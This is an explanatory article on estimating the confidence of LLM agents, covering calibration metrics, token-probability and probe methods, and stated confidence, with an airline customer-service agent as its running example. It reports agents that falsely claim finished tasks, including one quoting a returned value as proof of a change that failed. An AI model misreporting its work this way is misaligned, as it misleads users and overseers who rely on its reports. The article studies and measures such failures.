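# Estimating the uncertainty of LLM agents, and why LLM judges are used instead

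## What a confidence score is and how it is tested

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely an output of a large language model is to be correct. The output can be a one-line answer or the result of a long task the model carried out with software tools. These scores help people decide which outputs to accept, check or pass to a human. The field that studies them is called uncertainty quantification. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the field developed almost entirely around single questions with single answers, whereas models increasingly work in many steps.

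The usual alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output or its own. The judge often uses a rubric, a written list of criteria that sometimes have points attached.

### How a model writes, and what makes it an agent

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes, the model takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

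Suppose the text so far is "Your flight has been", and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "changed", 0.3 to "cancelled" and 0.1 to everything else. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, "changed". Sampling picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so about three replies in ten would continue with "cancelled". A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens, and setting it to zero is meant to give greedy decoding.

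The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in light of the ones before it:

p(reply | prompt) = Πᵢ p(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens)

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, treat this product as the counterpart of the probability an ordinary classifier assigns to its chosen category. It is the probability that the model writes those words, not the probability that they are true, so a probability of 0.6 on "changed" is poor evidence that anybody's flight has changed. Much of the difficulty in scoring language models comes from this difference.

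A model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop with tools. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the model produces either a message to a customer or a tool call at each turn. A tool call is a structured request, such as a flight search. The program runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The full record of actions, tool results and messages is called the trajectory.

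One different token early in a trajectory can lead to a different tool call, result and ending. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it. Agents that solved a task once often failed it on another run. The paper lists rounding in floating-point arithmetic and changing load on the provider's servers among the causes.

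### An airline agent

*τ-bench* tests customer-service agents. One of its two original domains is a mock airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has tools for looking things up and changing the database, and it must follow a written policy.

For example, a passenger with an economy ticket might ask for a later flight on the same day. The policy allows the change as long as the origin, destination and trip type stay the same. The agent has to find the reservation, check the fare, search for flights, list the details of the change, get an explicit yes, ask for a payment method, and only then call the tool that changes the booking. In the policy's words, "the API does not check these" fare rules, so only the agent can prevent a change that breaks them.

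This can go wrong in several ways. The agent may give the tool tomorrow's date, and the tool will accept it because that flight exists too. Or the ticket may be basic economy, and the agent may change the flight even though the policy forbids it. In either case, the agent can end with the same polite message that the reservation has been updated, so the passenger has no reason to check.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have finished a task that it failed, and measures how often this happens. Agents from eight model families failed 393 of 1,797 airline runs. In 45% of those failures, the agent's last message claimed that the job was done. In another 38%, the agent admitted that it could not finish, handed over to a human or was still asking whether to proceed. The remaining 17% were ambiguous because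 the message fitted both descriptions or neither. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases such as "successfully" and "has been", and human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures.

The error can be very small. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, describes an agent that had to switch off a user's automatic email reply. The agent passed the word "False" as text where the software needed the logical value False. The software treats any non-empty text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. The agent reported success and quoted the returned value as proof.

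For this reason, *τ-bench* counts a run as successful if the final database matches the goal state exactly and the agent's messages contain every fact the customer needed, regardless of how convincing its closing message is. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build agents, uses the same rule for its airline task. An LLM judge in that task also records whether the agent complied with the policy, but its verdict does not affect the score.

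The rule checks the outcome strictly but doesn't check all of the agent's conduct. Yao and colleagues concede that it can pass a run in which the agent changed a booking without asking for confirmation. The answer key has also contained errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. *τ³-Bench*, the current version from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, includes corrections. The policy is also ambiguous. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, notes that one clause bars changes to basic economy flights while another lets every passenger change cabin, and the policy does not specify whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight.

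### Calibration and discrimination

The standard measures take the correctness label as given, with y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure. Suppose the airline agent handles ten rebooking requests and gets seven right. A scoring method gives 0.9 to six of the runs, five of which succeeded, and 0.6 to the other four, two of which succeeded.

**Calibration** is agreement between confidence and frequency. A score c is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

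Pr(y = 1 | c = p) = p

so that runs with a score of 0.8 succeed 80% of the time. The ten runs miss this at both levels. At 0.9 the success rate was 5/6, or 83%, and at 0.6 it was 50%, so the method is somewhat overconfident throughout.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** condenses those gaps into one figure. It sorts N runs into bins of similar confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and weights each distance by the number of runs in the bin:

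ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |success rateₖ − average confidenceₖ|

In this example, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.08, where zero would be perfect. The result depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and Lin and colleagues say this weakness can change which of two methods scores better. If three of the four doubtful runs had succeeded, two separate bins would give an ECE of 0.10, but a single bin holding all ten runs would give 0.02, because overconfidence in one group would cancel underconfidence in the other. Ten runs are far too few for a real estimate.

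**Discrimination** is the ability of a score to rank successes above failures, whatever the numbers themselves are. The usual measure is **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random success has a higher score than a random failure:

AUROC = Pr(cᵢ > cⱼ | yᵢ = 1, yⱼ = 0), with a tie counting as half

Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher score in 10 pairs, the two tie in 9, and the failure has the higher score in 2. Counting each tie as half gives (10 + 4.5)/21 = 0.69. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Ties matter because many scoring methods produce only a handful of round numbers, which makes ties common.

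The **Brier score**, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score for the ten runs is 0.19, and lower is better. It needs no bins, and it responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Rabanser and colleagues subtract both ECE and the Brier score from 1, so higher is better in their results.

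**Selective prediction** puts the score to use. The system acts only when c ≥ γ, for some threshold γ, and otherwise abstains or hands over to a person. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = share of runs with c ≥ γ

selective risk = share of failures among the runs with c ≥ γ

With γ = 0.8, the airline would let six of the ten runs stand, a coverage of 60%. One of those six is wrong, so the selective risk is 17%, compared with 30% without a threshold. Lowering γ raises coverage but lets more errors through. Timing also matters for an agent, unlike for a question-answering system, because abstaining after the database write leaves the passenger on the wrong flight. The score has to be ready before the write, or somebody has to undo the change.

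### A forecast that is calibrated and useless

In Advani's collection, 1,404 of the 1,797 airline runs (78%) succeeded. If every run is given a score of 0.78, the score matches the success rate, so calibration is perfect and ECE is zero, up to rounding. But the score doesn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones, so AUROC is exactly 0.5 and a threshold can only accept every run or reject every run. Lin and colleagues show more generally that a constant score equal to the overall success rate is always calibrated but carries no information about which cases are right.

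Scores can also have a good AUROC but be poorly calibrated. For example, dividing all ten scores from the rebooking example by ten turns 0.9 into 0.09 and 0.6 into 0.06. This doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays the same, but the scores should no longer be read as probabilities.

| Score on the ten runs | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
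| Constant 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Original divided by ten | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Going by ECE alone, the best of the three is the one that cannot tell any run from any other. The Brier score puts the original ahead, though only just, and a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows why:

Brier = reliability − resolution + base-rate term

Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, resolution is the reward for separating likely successes from likely failures, and the base-rate term depends only on how often the agent succeeds. For the original score, the sum is 0.007 − 0.027 + 0.21 = 0.19. For the constant, reliability and resolution are both zero, so the sum is 0.21.

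Poor calibration is a less serious defect than a failure to rank runs. With enough labelled runs, an analyst can correct calibration by remapping the scores, for example from 0.9 to 0.83 and from 0.6 to 0.5, without changing the ranking. If every run has the same score, no remapping can produce a ranking. But setting a threshold from costs requires calibration as well as ranking. If a wrong rebooking costs the airline $200 and a human agent costs $20, the software should act alone only when 200 × (1 − c) is below 20, which means the confidence score c must be above 0.9. This calculation is valid only if runs scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

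In real agents, too, calibration can improve without discrimination improving. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent releases on both *τ-bench* and GAIA, a set of research-assistant tasks involving web browsing and files. Discrimination had generally improved on *τ-bench* but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. These results all describe one score per finished run. Calibration at each point of a trajectory is a separate and harder requirement.

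### Missing knowledge and ambiguous requests

The cause of a low confidence score cannot be determined from the score alone. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, which concerns one answer, from uncertainty, which is the spread of belief over all possible answers. Uncertainty has two classical sources.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Shorinwa and colleagues asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, and it answered 6. The correct digit is 5, and more knowledge would have removed the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself, such as the fall of a fair coin or a question with several valid readings. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?" Even a perfect model cannot give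 a single right answer without knowing which country is meant.

The airline agent meets both, and they call for different actions. If it has no record of the passenger's fare class, it should look up the reservation, since asking the passenger would be slower and less reliable. If the passenger wants "the later flight" and there are flights at three and six, the agent should ask which one, because no database holds the answer and a guess could lead to a wrong booking. Models appear to be weak at asking. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that models seek clarification a third as often as people do.

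A single number cannot tell the agent which action to take. The classical theory separates the two sources by imagining many versions of a model, all consistent with the training data, and measuring spread as entropy:

total entropy = average entropy within each version + disagreement between versions

Aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy within versions, which comes from ambiguity, and epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between versions, which comes from missing knowledge. If two versions of the airline model both assign a 50% chance to the three o'clock flight and 50% to the six o'clock flight, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one version assigns a 100% chance that the ticket is economy and the other assigns a 100% chance that it is basic economy, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

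The problem, as Lin and colleagues explain, is that a company deploys one version of a model. With no other version to disagree with it, the epistemic term is zero by construction, and the formula counts all uncertainty as ambiguity, including plain ignorance. Tools make the two even harder to separate. An unreliable flight search looks like noise to the agent at that moment, but the agent can often reduce that noise by running the search again.

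## Confidence from token probabilities and hidden activations

The confidence scores that need the least extra computation use the probability of each token and the internal activations that produce it, both of which the model already computes as it writes. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls these latent information methods. Many of them need only one answer and no second model, so they add almost no computation to a run.

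### From token probabilities to one score

The simplest score is the sequence probability, the product of all the token probabilities in a reply. It depends heavily on length. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 0.95. A 20-token reply then scores 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, and a 200-token reply scores 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004. A threshold of 0.1 would accept the short reply and reject the long one, even though the long one may be just as correct.

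Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as *Functional Entropy* (2026) does for computer code:

c = (Πᵢ pᵢ)^(1/n) = exp((1/n) · Σᵢ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens, and the result is 0.95 for both replies. However, *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that dividing by length can overcorrect and penalise short replies instead. On the mathematics problems in *TokUR* (2025), normalising made the ranking worse because shorter solutions were more often right and length alone was a competitive score.

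Token entropy also takes into account the tokens that the model did not write. At each position it measures how widely the probability spreads over the candidates:

H = −Σₖ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

Suppose the model writes a date that it gave a probability of 0.5. If one other date has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If 32 other dates share the remaining 0.5 equally, the entropy is 3.5 bits. The written token has the same probability in both cases, but the model has narrowed down the choice much less in the second.

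An analyst can average the entropy over the reply or take its highest value at any position. *Functional Entropy* computes the entropy H over the K most likely tokens and rescales it to 1 − H/log K, so that 1 means all the probability is on one token. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses only the first token that carries any of the answer's content, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". That makes sense when the answer is a name, but in a tool call, the token that determines whether the call is correct can be anywhere.

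### Different words for the same answer

All these scores measure uncertainty about words, and much of that uncertainty has nothing to do with the content. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If the three replies have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and other cities share the remaining 0.1, the most likely reply scores only 0.4, although the model puts 0.9 on Paris. Token entropy has the same defect, since the first word could be "Paris", "It's" or "The".

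The right quantity would be the total probability of all replies with the same meaning:

p(meaning | prompt) = Σ p(reply | prompt), over all replies with that meaning

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with length (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Semantic Entropy Probes*). Methods that need the total have to estimate it from a sample of answers, which takes more compute than scoring a single answer.

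Long written reasoning contains many of these harmless choices. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) examined which tokens most often had low probabilities. Some were words such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", which the model could have replaced without changing the argument. Others, such as "messed" and "misunderstood", coincided with confusion in the reasoning. The score separated correct from incorrect solutions best when it used only the 10% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Including more than about 15% weakened the signal, because the model was nearly certain of the remaining tokens in both correct and incorrect solutions.

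### One wrong argument among routine tokens

Dilution by routine tokens is worse in tool calls, where most of the text is fixed syntax. Suppose the airline agent's call to change a booking has 40 tokens. The model gives 39 of them a probability of 0.999 and the token for the day of travel 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.98, which suggests near certainty even though the date may well be wrong. The product is 0.48 and the lowest token probability is 0.5, so either would reveal the uncertainty.

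Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, found this pattern in real calls. They tested eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on single requests that required function calls. In one failure, a model looking up Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* added the argument "year=1882", which did not belong in the call. Almost every token in the call had a probability close to 1, but the start of the wrong argument was one of the few exceptions. Across the eight models, the average token probability was 0.97 for function calls and 0.71 for a set of ordinary factual questions. Fewer than 90% of the calls were correct, so a score based on the average was badly overconfident.

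The product of the token probabilities ranked the calls best, with an AUROC of 0.76 on all solvable requests combined, compared with 0.72 for the lowest token probability and 0.71 for the average. The lowest token probability was the best calibrated, with an error of 0.075 on a smoothed version of ECE. The product had an error of 0.147 because multiplying many numbers below 1 made it underconfident, and the average had the largest error.

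Ye and colleagues then used parsing rules to drop the routine tokens, which the syntax dictates, and keep those that choose a function, an argument or a value. This cut the product's calibration error from 0.147 to 0.091, but AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, which was not a statistically significant difference. Abstaining on the 30% of cases whose calls scored as least certain still raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on requests that needed several calls chosen from a larger set of functions.

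An AUROC in the high 0.70s also means that many wrong calls score higher than right ones. Token probabilities can reveal an error only if the model gave some probability to an alternative. An agent that misapplies the rule on basic economy fares can write the forbidden change with every token's probability near 1. Reasoning before the call makes this more likely, because each token's probability depends on the text before it. Once the agent has written that it will book the three o'clock flight, the tokens for three o'clock are almost certain to follow in the call, even if the passenger wanted a different flight.

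### How post-training changes the probabilities

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply people prefer.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, but that post-training made this calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites the report for this effect, and adds that calibration can get worse even while accuracy improves. Multiple choice is the most favourable case for token probabilities, because the whole answer is a single letter and its probability isn't affected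 by length or paraphrase.

Newer models show the same effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It used each of the four options' probabilities as a confidence score, not only the chosen one's.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
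|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

On average, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22, and in each family the smaller model's calibration worsened more than the larger one's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got these post-training figures using prompts in the usual chat format. When they gave the post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, the average ECE was still 0.19, so most of the increase came from the training itself.

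Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining might produce calibrated probabilities. Pretraining penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct next token. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. A model that gives 70% to answers that are right only 60% of the time could reduce its penalty by lowering that probability, so training should push it to do so. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this sort would reduce the penalty. The explanation also assumes, plausibly, that pretraining finds these adjustments. Reinforcement learning instead maximises a reward, which creates no comparable pressure towards calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite evidence that the reward models used in this training give higher scores to confident replies whether or not they are correct.

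To test the explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence score. They therefore measured calibration over meanings rather than single tokens. They compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and one fine-tuned on example conversations, both trained with the −log p penalty, were better calibrated than a third that had also gone through direct preference optimisation. That method trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and does not use a proper scoring rule.

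Base models were also poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, yet it made up much less than 100% of the sampled answers. This also follows from the explanation, because a model can adjust its probabilities from the first token only if it can predict, before it begins to write, how often it will end up with each answer. That is usually much harder for a long calculation than for naming a capital city.

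Remapping the scores can correct this kind of miscalibration, but the remapping has to match the model and prompt format, and further post-training can make it obsolete.

### Probes on hidden activations

A model passes text through a series of layers before it produces probabilities for the next token. At every layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Activations can contain information that is missing from the model's answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which the correct answer ranked highest in a model's internal representations while the model repeatedly wrote something else.

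A probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness from activations. The simplest version is linear:

c = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher has the model answer questions with known answers, marks each response right or wrong, and fits w and b so that c is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The language model doesn't change. Each new score takes one short calculation.

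The probe can run before the model writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the end of the question in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes trained on trivia predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions better than the models' stated confidence did. With an agent, this score would be available before the agent changed a database.

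Probing works less well when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning that the model has yet to write. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* notes that the probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did worse on mathematics. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested probes that predict whether the majority of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, would be right. With the model set to high reasoning effort, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76, so the activations held some information that the linear probe could not pick up. When the task was to predict how often the model would succeed, the network lost more accuracy than the linear probe at high effort.

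A probe may achieve a good AUROC by recognising easy questions, without detecting anything like the model's own uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues encountered this problem with a set of biomedical questions, many of which had yes-or-no answers. A probe could score well on that set just by detecting which questions were yes-or-no. Answer length and phrasing offer similar shortcuts, and a probe that relies on them will fail on questions where they no longer work.

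### Probes that predict semantic entropy

In 2024, Kossen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by changing the probe's target to semantic entropy, the spread of repeated answers over distinct meanings. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained a linear probe to predict that label from the activations of one further answer. Repeated sampling is necessary only during training, which doesn't require an answer key.

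On the question sets they were trained on, semantic entropy probes and ordinary correctness probes detected wrong answers about equally well. On unfamiliar sets, the semantic entropy probes scored 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points higher, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from a model's activations because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on outside facts.

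One of their experiments supports this. When they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, although it was trained without such passages.

The probes still did worse than sampling ten answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is low, so even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give a low uncertainty estimate.

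### Transfer to new kinds of question

Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, kept correctness as the target and tried to remove the shortcuts from the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. The word is accurate if it is "True" after a correct answer or "False" after a wrong one. With equal numbers of all four combinations, neither the answer's length nor the added word predicts the label on its own. The probe has to combine the added word with information in the activations about whether the answer is correct.

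Small neural networks were trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested without further training on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The table compares their AUROC with that of ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers.

| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | balanced | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
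| Llama 3.2 3B | ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | balanced | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | balanced | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The balanced probes did better in five of the six transfer tests. For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes did better than the balanced ones on familiar questions but worse on new ones, as expected if they had learned shortcuts. However, the two kinds of probe also read the activations at different tokens, which may account for some of the difference. The PopQA results are also harder to interpret because models often responded to its ambiguous questions by asking for clarification, which the automatic marking counted as a wrong answer.

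Bhandari and colleagues also tested how much of Gemma's activations the probe needed by compressing them from 2,304 dimensions to 16. The probe kept 72% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA, but its results on PopQA became indistinguishable from chance. The part of the signal that carries over to unusual questions seems to be spread across more dimensions, so researchers can easily miss it if they test a probe only on questions like those in its training set.

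These are small models answering short factual questions, and even here the best transfer result is an AUROC of 0.74. An airline that wanted a probe for rebooking would do better to train one on its own labelled cases than to reuse one trained on trivia.

### What closed models reveal

All of these methods depend on how much of the model users can access. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a model a black box if users receive only its text, a gray box if they also receive something like token probabilities, and a white box if they can read its activations and parameters. An open-weight model is a white box for anyone who runs it on their own hardware, while the leading closed models are mostly black boxes for their customers.

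*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn token probabilities for its reasoning models, Google had switched them off for Gemini 3, and Anthropic had never offered them. No leading provider gave access to activations. None of the 13 methods in the study that used probabilities, activations or other internal signals could run on the three closed models it tested. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) also had to leave out all such methods for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

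One partial exception comes from *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, where a user reported getting token probabilities from those two models with reasoning turned off. The models stopped returning them when the user required output in a fixed data format, the kind of output programs most often have to check. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) cautions that even when a provider returns probabilities, the provider's way of calculating them is neither transparent nor deterministic.

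When a language model's token probabilities and activations are unavailable, a separate model can estimate from the text of its responses whether they are correct. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model on responses from seven language models. The trained model reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from those seven, and also worked to some degree on thirteen models not used in training. Because it relies only on text, it cannot detect uncertainty that the text doesn't show.

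## Asking the model how sure it is

The most direct way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Researchers call a score that the model writes itself **stated confidence**. A typical prompt requests an answer and a number from 0 to 100. Other prompts offer a list of phrases, which the analyst converts to numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, for example, used seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly between 0 and 1. Stated confidence works on any model that returns text and uses only a few extra tokens.

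**P(True)** instead uses the probability of a single token as the score. The prompt shows the model a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability that the model gives to "True" as its next token. For the airline agent, the prompt could contain the passenger's request, the fare rules and the drafted call that would change the booking. Paraphrase causes few problems here because the verdict is a single word however the answer is phrased. But providers of the leading closed models mostly withhold token probabilities, so research on those models relies largely on stated confidence.

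### From early results to open models in 2026

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022 and found that language models could express calibrated confidence in their answers when prompted suitably. A year later, Tian and colleagues reported that, for models trained with human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was often too high, though less so in more capable models. They suggested that models might be imitating the way people express certainty.

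Newer open models do not show the advantage that Tian and colleagues found. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the six models from their multiple-choice test how confident they were in each of the four options in turn. The table shows the average ECE across the six models.

| Source of the score | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
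| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The test puts stated confidence at a disadvantage. A high letter probability for one option forces the others down, but a model that assesses each option separately can state 90% confidence in all four, even though three are wrong. In ordinary use, the model assesses only the answer it chose, and the error is probably smaller.

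Confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models identical answers, once in the model's part of the conversation and once in the user's. Confidence was higher for answers in the model's part, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases. The difference in stated percentages was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. A developer can reduce overconfidence simply by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. This narrows but does not close the gap between post-trained and base models.

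### Stated confidence in frontier models

Some larger commercial models do much better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. These required spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recall of a particular word in a well-known book, or facts that a model could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give an expected Brier score of 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, and GPT-5 at its standard setting scored 0.12. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.37.

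The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so part of this success comes from knowing the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83% of the questions right and would have scored 0.14 by stating 83% confidence every time. The confidence levels it actually gave lowered that score by a little over a quarter. The study's one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, got only 71% right and would have scored 0.21 by stating 71% every time. The volunteer's actual confidence levels halved that score, to 0.105. One person is weak evidence for a comparison, but the models' lead in accuracy did not come with an equal lead in judging which answers were right.

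Overconfidence is most harmful when an agent reports high confidence, because that is when a company would let it act alone. On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the models tested had their largest errors at high or very high confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception, with an error of only 0.05 at the highest level.

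A model can also be well calibrated on one task and overconfident on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models 34 chart-reading questions, each in three variants. GPT-5.6-sol stated 98% confidence on average and got 97% right. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated only 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models in *ConfidenceBench*, stated 98% and got 84% right. Sánchez reports that on a harder task, in which agents searched financial documents, models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

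### Why models are overconfident

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces confident falsehoods to both stages of training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a pretrained model can get them right only if they appear often enough in its training data. For an idealised set of such facts, the paper proves that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear in that data exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

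Post-training could teach the model to write "I don't know" in these cases, but the usual grading discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for abstaining. Even that one may score "I don't know" below an answer containing false statements.

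Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t in the test instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer:

expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 90%. That is also the airline's threshold for letting its agent rebook alone.

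Without such a penalty, a method that prevents errors can lower a model's score. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four frontier models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain whenever the two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Accuracy therefore fell for each model, and a developer choosing between versions by accuracy would have rejected the change.

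This argument explains why models guess, but it explains inflated confidence less well, because a model could guess and still state 30% confidence. Ordinary grading ignores the stated confidence, so it doesn't reward accuracy in that number. Training on human preferences may push the number up, since the reward models it uses tend to favour confident replies.

The number a model states may also have little to do with the computation that produced its answer. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which the prompt describes a biased coin, such as one that lands heads 70% of the time. The models state the probability correctly when asked, but their token probabilities for sampling heads or tails do not match it.

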